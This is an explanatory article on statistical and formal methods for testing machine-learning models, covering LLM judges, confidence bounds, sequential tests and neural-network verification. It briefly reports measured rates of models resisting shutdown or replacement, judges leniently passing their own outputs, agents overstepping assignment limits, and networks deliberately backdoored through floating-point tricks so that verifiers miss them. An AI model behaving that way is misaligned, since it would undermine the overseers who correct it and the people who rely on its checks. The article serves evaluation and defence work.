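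### What an imperfect judge does to the count

Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs violate a rule. The judge catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable outputs. In 10,000 tests, the expected numbers are:

| | Judge reports a violation | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable output | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

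Only 180 of the 670 reported violations are real, or about 27%. The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

Catching more violations barely raises the share of reports that are real. A judge that caught all 200 would raise it to 29%, while one that cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The share also falls as the model under test improves, because fewer of its outputs are violations. If 20% of the outputs were violations, 82% of the original judge's reports would be real.

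*RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents whose tools return wrong results without an error message, compares a model judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 100 runs. A majority of the reviewers judged the task solved in 89 runs, while the model judge marked it solved in 69. The verdicts differed on 24 runs, and in 22 of these the model judge reported a failure where the reviewers found a success. By the human verdicts, only 9 of the model judge's 31 reported failures (29%) were real.

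A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978, which for violations becomes:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert the highest acceptable rate into a threshold for the judge's reported rate. A limit of 2% becomes a threshold of 6.7%.

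People have to label outputs to measure the judge's error rates, and they need many labels when violations are rare. If the judge's 5% error rate was measured on 200 acceptable outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate would run from 0% to about 5.5%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 10,000 labelled outputs. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 3,000 outputs.

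This agrees with Lee and colleagues' general proof that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labelling alone when about half the outputs are correct. They also examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found none accurate enough to beat direct human labelling.

A judge is more useful for finding violations than for counting them. In the example, a person who reads random outputs finds one violation in every 50 outputs, while a person who reads only the outputs the judge reported finds one in about four. The correction formula adjusts the total but doesn't identify which 180 reports are real.

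Testers can also limit what they use the judge for. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of an assignment under pressure to finish it, first counts the violations that a program can verify, which gives a lower bound on the total. A judge then looks for others, but it flags too many, so the study also reports an estimate adjusted for the judge's measured error rates.

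### One model for the rule, the test and the verdict

The arithmetic assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of how the test was produced. This assumption fails if the same model writes the rule, the test and the verdict, because it can make the same mistake in all three.

Suppose the developer of the news prompt accepts two categories for an article, but the model that writes the rules interprets the prompt as allowing only one. It writes the rule "name exactly one category" and generates a headline to test it, about Google and quantum computing, which fits both technology and business. The model under test names both, and the judge reports a violation. The judge has applied the rule correctly, but the report is wrong because the rule doesn't match what the developer intended. A missed requirement is harder to notice, because the model writes no rule or tests for it and the results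 don't show that anything is missing.

The three tools are exposed to this problem in different ways. In LLMorph's experiments, Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the models tested, but a separate similarity model compared the answers. PromptPex gives its judge the original prompt instead of the extracted rules, so a wrong rule leads to a false report only if the judge misreads the prompt too. However, the judge and the rule writer are both OpenAI models, which makes a shared misreading more likely. For Bloom's published benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 carried out every stage, although people wrote the behaviour descriptions.

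A judge may also favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for yes-or-no verdicts on single rules that a program can check, so they knew the right verdicts. In a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. For instructions such as "no commas", the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges.

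This bias leads to missed violations, the opposite of the false alarms in the example. In PromptPex, gpt-oss had the lowest rate of non-compliance. It comes from the same company as the judge, but it was also the most capable model, so the low rate could reflect leniency, skill or both. In Bloom's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.1 showed no simple favouritism on at least one behaviour. It gave itself an elicitation rate of 85% for resisting shutdown or replacement, close to the 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

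Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent favouritism is uncertainty. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, which also makes it hard for the model to judge any answer. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival model's, and measured how often the judge still preferred its own answer. They then repeated the test with that answer replaced by a similarly poor one from another model. The judges often preferred the replacement too, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

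Their experiments used choices between two answers. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias in single verdicts remains after they account for difficulty. A tester needs to know the cause mainly to choose a remedy. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, but it can't help a judge that can't identify the correct answer.

### People, other judges and audits

The easiest safeguard is for a person to read the rules before the tests run. The tagging prompt has only four output rules, so this takes a minute, while reading thousands of outputs takes days. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) used a tool to extract expected behaviours from the documentation of ordinary software and a model to filter out the invalid ones. Human reviewers confirmed 48 of 50 sampled behaviours that the model had accepted. But to find a rule missing from the list, someone has to compare the list with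 the prompt.

Reviewers should also give their own verdict before they see the judge model's. In *RITE*, the majority verdict of reviewers working blind agreed with the judge on 76 of the 100 runs. After reviewers saw the judge's verdicts and reasons, 84% of their individual responses agreed with it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts majority verdicts and the other individual responses. The study treats the blind verdicts as its main evidence because the judge's explanations might have swayed the reviewers.

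Using a judge from a different company removes one obvious source of bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) analysed 13,760 verdicts on medical conversations and answers, and found that self-preference persisted with or without a list of grading criteria. It also recommends panels of judges from several families.

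Agreement within a panel of models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learned from similar text may misread a prompt in the same way. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts agreement between its own two automated judges as corroboration but not as independent validation.

The remaining option is an audit, in which people label a random sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed, because the reported violations don't show how many it missed. It should also come from the same kind of test that the judge will be used on. The correction used by Lee and colleagues still works if violations are more common in the new tests than in the audited ones, but not if the judge's error rates have changed. An audit of ordinary inputs may therefore be a poor guide to the judge's error rates on the borderline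 inputs that PromptPex tends to generate.

The auditors make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an audit measures how often the judge agrees with the human labellers, which is the same as accuracy only if they are always right. Sometimes the rule itself is the problem. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests for a requested behaviour from records of real agents at work. Its panel of judges matched human pass-or-fail verdicts 81% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The reviewers' main complaint was that the scoring rules didn't clearly separate neighbouring scores, which a better judge or a larger audit wouldn't fix.

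If a rule is precise enough to check with code, the tester doesn't need a judge. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, the 12 judges were right on 81% to 91% of the instructions that code could check. One of those instructions was to use no commas, which a single line of Python can check correctly every time.

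## What a test run can and cannot certify

A single violation in a run of 5,000 tests can prove that a property is false. If all 5,000 tests pass, the property may still be false, but under certain conditions the run gives an upper bound on how often it fails.

### What one violation proves

Suppose the bank's model grants a loan to an applicant who earns 50,000 and denies it to the same applicant at 55,000. The argument against the property has four premises:

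1. The property claims to hold for every pair of applicants in which income rises and nothing else changes.
2. This is such a pair.
3. The model outputs "grant" for the lower income and "deny" for the higher one.
4. The postcondition forbids that combination.

The property is therefore false for this model, however many later tests pass. To conclude that the model is at fault, the bank needs a fifth premise, that the property should hold.

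The second premise fails if a helper function changed the wrong column, and the fourth can fail if a language model judged the outputs. Anyone can check the third premise by running the model again on the saved inputs, but rounding differences may change the result. A score that falls from 0.50000 to 0.49999 on one computer might not change on another.

The organisers of an annual contest for verification tools used to accept a counterexample that came close enough to breaking the property, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The input must meet the precondition exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the recomputed output falls short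 of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result against a tool that claims a proof.

The third premise is also weaker if the model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model ignores income and grants every loan with probability 95%, deciding afresh each time. It will output "grant" and then "deny" in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of tests, or about 240 times in 5,000. Each violation refutes the claim that the model never switches from "grant" to "deny" when income rises, but none is evidence that higher income counts against an applicant.

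### What a run without violations proves

The budget calculation used (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent tests all pass when the violation rate is p. The same expression limits the rate after a clean run, meaning one without violations. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

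| Tests without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | One violation in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 34 tests |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 tests |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1,670 tests |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 16,700 tests |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 tests |

The 95% describes the method. If many testers calculated bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 0.06%. That chance would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.

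A tester can still put an upper bound on the failure rate after a violation. One violation in 5,000 tests raises that bound from 0.06% to about 0.095%. The violation proves the property false, but the tester can say that it rarely fails.

Most users test several properties. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 30 independent runs, the chance that at least one is too low could reach 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of properties:

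1 − (0.05/30)^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.13%

With this bound, the chance of any error among the 30 is at most 5%, even if the runs are not independent. The correction only about doubles the bound. Running about 10,700 tests per property would bring it back to 0.06%.

If a tester finds violations of 24 of the 30 properties and wants bounds for the other six, the divisor is still 30, because any of the 30 could have passed by luck.

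### When the bound does not apply

The formula assumes independent tests. A harness that draws 250 applicants and tries 20 different raises on each runs 5,000 tests, but tests on the same applicant tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, they provide no more information than 250 tests, and the bound is 1.2%.

The bound also applies only to the input source that produced the tests. For the COMPAS network, the 50,000 tests that removed felonies found no violations, which gives a bound of 0.006%. The tests that added felonies had a violation rate of at least 0.86%, because they reached different pairs of records.

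The mix of real applicants may differ from the mix tested. If the bank knows that no kind of applicant is more than ten times as common among real applicants as in the tests, it can multiply the bound by ten, from 0.06% to 0.6%. It can't calculate a bound for applicants that the harness never generates.

A solver or a gradient search doesn't draw inputs at random, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to it. A search that finds no violations may be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests if it concentrated on inputs where violations seemed likely, or weaker if it kept returning to one small region, and the number of tests doesn't show which.

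Testers can introduce a similar problem by repeating a run with new seeds until one is clean and reporting only that run, which overstates the evidence. If the true violation rate is 0.06%, a single run of 5,000 tests has a 5% chance of finding no violations, but the chance that at least one of three such runs finds none is about 14%.

Removing duplicate failures doesn't affect a run without violations, but it distorts the violation rate in other runs. According to Isychev and colleagues, NOMOS returns only the unique failing tests. Suppose ten of a dataset's 1,000 records always lead to a violation. A run of 5,000 random tests will have about 50 violations, which gives the correct rate of 1%. At most ten of those violations are distinct, so counting only unique failures gives a rate of no more than 0.2%. The harness also counts all violations, and that total is the right number to use for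 the rate.

### Why a low rate may not be low enough

If a model answers ten million requests a day and breaks a rule in 0.06% of them, it breaks the rule 6,000 times a day. To support a claim that it breaks the rule at most ten times a day, the tester would need about three million tests without a violation.

The violations may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group, and the model violates the property for 60% of that group and nobody else. The overall violation rate is 0.06%. Only about five of 5,000 random tests would involve the group, and about three of those would be violations. These would show that the property is false, but the tester might not notice that all three came from the same group. A separate run of 100 tests drawn only from the group would find about 60 violations.

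An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random, and can send the same violating input repeatedly. A model that fails on 0.06% of test inputs could therefore fail on every request in an attack. At that rate, random guessing would find a violating input after about 1,700 attempts on average, and a guided search might need far fewer.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

For a model whose answers vary, "the reply always contains only the tag" is usually too strict. A more useful property is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the reply contains only the tag. No single reply can refute this, so the tester has to estimate that probability.

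Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, does this for agents, programs in which a language model chooses the steps and uses software tools. The tester runs the agent several times on the same input and marks each result as acceptable or not. AgentAssay then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a required rate of 85%, the results might be:

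| Runs | Acceptable results | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |
| 50 | 35 (70%) | 56.2% to 80.9% | fail |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 200 runs to show that it meets a required success rate of 85%. Under Bhardwaj's rule for releasing new versions, an inconclusive result goes to a person for review.

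All the runs in such a test use one input, so a pass applies only to that input. An agent that always succeeds on nine of ten customer requests and always fails on the other has an average pass rate of 90%, but repeating any one request would give a pass rate of either 100% or 0%. The runs must also be independent. Bhardwaj warns that some providers return stored answers to identical requests, so 50 runs may produce 50 copies of one answer. Bhardwaj also warns that a provider may update the model partway through a test.

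### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A tester who checks the interval after every few runs and stops at the first clear verdict will be wrong more often than one who checks only once, because each check is another chance for an unlucky streak to produce the wrong verdict. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every run and still controls the error rate.

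The tester chooses two pass rates, one that is good enough and one that is too low, for example 90% and 80%. The tester also chooses the acceptable risks, here a 5% chance of failing an agent whose rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%. The test keeps a ratio that shows how much more likely the results so far would be at 80% than at 90%. The ratio starts at 1 and changes after each run:

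- An acceptable result multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
- An unacceptable result multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

The agent fails if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18, and passes if it falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.1053.

| Results so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 acceptable, 0 unacceptable | 0.0948 | stop and pass |
| 20 acceptable, 1 unacceptable | 0.1897 | continue |
| 25 acceptable, 1 unacceptable | 0.1052 | stop and pass |
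| 4 acceptable, 5 unacceptable | 19.98 | stop and fail |

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the same example, but the formulas in the paper give 54 in both cases. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 100 for the same risks.

The test takes longest when the true rate is between the two chosen rates of 80% and 90%, with an average of about 80 runs at 85%. An individual test can take much longer, so the tester needs to limit the number of runs, and a test that reaches the limit is inconclusive. An agent between those rates may also pass or fail, and neither verdict would be an error under the chosen risks. A pass therefore means that an agent at 80% or below would have passed at most one time in ten, not that the true rate is at least 90%.

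### What AgentAssay saves

Bhardwaj compared several ways of checking whether an agent has become worse, using four language models and three kinds of task:

| Method | New runs per check | Average cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 |
| Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 |
| Wald's test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 |
| Full system, using stored records | 0 | $0 |

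Wald's test saved 78% by using fewer runs, but that is the best case. The agents produced an acceptable result every time, so every repetition ended after 22 runs, the fewest in which a test can pass. For an agent closer to the required rate, the saving would be nearer to half. None of the agents had become worse at its task, so the experiment also doesn't show how often a 22-run test would detect such a decline.

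Each fingerprint is a set of 14 numbers that describe a run, including the tools the agent used and the length of its output. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates detected none. The paper's text also gives 79% for the fingerprints. A changed fingerprint may be worth investigating, but an agent can change its behaviour without violating any property.

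The full system's 100% saving comes from reusing traces, which are stored records of runs that have already been paid for. Traces are useful for checking an existing agent against a new rule, for instance to see whether its past replies had the right format. They can't show how a new version behaves, because nobody has run it yet, a point Bhardwaj also makes. The 100% saving therefore doesn't apply when a developer has just changed a prompt. Bhardwaj notes that old traces can still serve as the baseline, so only the new version needs fresh runs.

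### Proofs about a region of inputs

Verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", the last often because it ran out of time. DNNV, the framework by Shriver and colleagues, runs the network on each counterexample to confirm that it is a real violation.

A proof is only as broad as its region. These are some of the problems in the 2026 competition:

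| Network | Adjustable numbers | Region in one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges for five measurements |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | In most cases, readings close to one recorded case |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One small picture, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with between one and all 150,528 of its pixel values changed |

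The table lists what the organisers asked the tools to prove, not what the tools proved. A proof for VGG16 would cover one photograph and its near copies, so the size of the network is a poor guide to how much of its behaviour anyone has verified. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and were about 60% accurate.

Ladner and colleagues also report that the competition's old file format couldn't directly express a property that uses the same network more than once. The loan property is one example, because it compares two outputs of one model. The version released in 2026 removes that restriction.

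### Proofs about pairs of inputs

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, verify properties of pairs of inputs over the whole input space. They place two copies of a network side by side so that an existing verifier, Marabou, can search for a pair that violates the property.

No useful network can satisfy a rule that small changes to an input must never alter its label, so testers usually start from real examples. Athavale and colleagues instead restrict the rule to confident predictions. If the network gives its chosen label a probability above κ for one input, it must give the same label to any input that differs only slightly. The network can satisfy this rule near the boundary between two labels if its confidence there is no higher than κ.

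They trained networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets. For fairness, where the two people differ in a sensitive feature and are otherwise nearly the same, they obtained these results:

| Network | Sensitive feature | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
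| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 2 hours 51 minutes |

In the counterexample at 0.99, the network labeled one person with at least 99% confidence but gave a different label to a nearly identical person of another ethnicity.

The proof at 0.999 confidence calls for more caution. Marabou can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so Athavale and colleagues use an approximation and prove a limit on its error. At their settings, the approximate confidence may be up to 0.01 too low with two labels, and the possible error is larger with three. If the 0.999 threshold applies to the approximate confidence, their theorem guarantees nothing about the real network, because it would cover only inputs whose true confidence exceeds 1, which is impossible.

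They also proved robustness for the networks trained on three of the datasets at every confidence above 0.5. With two labels, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so the rule then covers practically every prediction. A network can satisfy it only if small changes in numerical features almost never alter the label. One of the three, which predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, was 77% accurate. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be nearly as accurate, and it would satisfy the rule because its label never changes.

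### Why a proof may not cover the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it down. In 64-bit floating point, the answer is 1. The order also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 in both formats.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that behave differently on different computers. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a unit that performs a sum like the one above. When the sum has one value, the network works normally and is 98.11% accurate, but when it has the other,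 the network changes its answers and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

Szász and colleagues built five such networks and used them to test eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Every verifier missed the change triggered by a different number format. Of the three changes triggered by the order of addition, every verifier caught the easiest and missed the hardest, although the hardest didn't occur in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

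A trap like this exists only if someone plants it deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are tiny and matter mainly for inputs close to a boundary. But a bank that buys a model from a supplier can't rule out a trap by verifying the model's file.

Testing avoids part of this problem because it runs the real program, but only if the harness runs the model as the bank does. One of the altered networks was 0.11% accurate on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, and 98.11% accurate when it received ten at once. A harness that sends inputs one at a time could therefore give the wrong result for a system that processes them in batches.

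### Networks with exact proofs

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding in most of its networks. A language model wrote each network's weights directly from a description of the task, without training, and most of the weights are small integers or simple binary fractions. If the absolute values of the terms in a sum total no more than 16,777,216 times the smallest step the sum uses, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic computes the sum exactly, in any order.

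The researchers proved that 12 of 15 networks give the right answer for every input in a stated domain. These 12 have between 127 and 194,618 adjustable numbers. One checks the final digit of a 16-digit card number. The researchers verified it without trying all 10¹⁶ card numbers by processing the digits one by one and tracking only 145 possible intermediate states. Another network gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, although its answers were off by one day until the researchers corrected one number.

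The proofs depend on the computer's settings and no longer hold if it switches to 16-bit numbers or certain faster multiplication methods. They also cover only inputs within the domain. For example, the shortest-path network is exact for distances up to 4,096 but outputs 4,096 for anything longer, without a warning.

These results don't extend to a typical loan model, because training produces numbers that are not small integers and because lending, unlike these tasks, has no complete rule that defines the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule used by itself.

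### Models that generate sequences

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token changes the probabilities of the next. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) verifies the probability that a whole sequence satisfies a rule. In its main example, a small version of GPT-2 with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens lists the manufacturing steps for a part. One rule requires the steps that shape the part to come before those that finish its surface.

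For each part, their program builds a tree of possible outputs. It follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, abandons very unlikely branches, and adds up the probability of everything it leaves out. Suppose the complete sequences that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 88%, those that break it have a total of 2%, and the program left out the remaining 10%. The true probability of satisfying the rule is then between 88% and 98%, and the probability of breaking it is between 2% and 12%.

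Even if no sequence in the tree breaks the rule, the model may still break it in the part the program left out. Spieker and colleagues therefore point out that a result of zero doesn't certify that there are no violations. The program can narrow the range by exploring more branches.

A model trained on 15% of the data had perfect accuracy on the test set when it always chose the most likely token. It still assigned more than 9% of its probability to sequences that this method never selects but random sampling sometimes would.

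The six features that describe a part have only 7,840 possible combinations, so testers can check every input to this model, which is impossible for a general language model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies a similar method to models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but each result covers one prompt and a limited number of tokens. The tool builds a tree of possible replies. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until it reaches a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%, or a maximum number of tokens. If every step keeps exactly 90%, the tree covers 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the probability after ten tokens, and 12% after twenty. A proof that no sequence in the tree is biased would then leave most twenty-token replies unchecked.

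### Proofs about a surrogate

When a model is too large or too secret to verify, a tester can verify a surrogate tree instead. Suppose a solver proves that the tree satisfies the loan property for every pair of applicants. If the bank's model violates the property for some pair, the model and the tree must disagree about at least one of the two applicants. The model's violation rate is therefore no higher than the share of pairs with at least one such disagreement.

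A proof about the tree supports only a statistical claim about the model, because the tester has to estimate how often the two disagree. If the tree's output differs from the model's for 2% of applicants, up to 4% of pairs may contain a disagreement, so the proof limits the model's violation rate only to 4%. Testing the model directly on 5,000 pairs without finding a violation would give a limit of 0.06%.

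Even if the model and the tree agree on every applicant tested, using the tree has no advantage over testing the property directly. If they agree on both applicants in 5,000 random pairs, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.06%, and so is the bound on the violation rate. This takes 10,000 model calls, as many as a direct test needs for the same bound.
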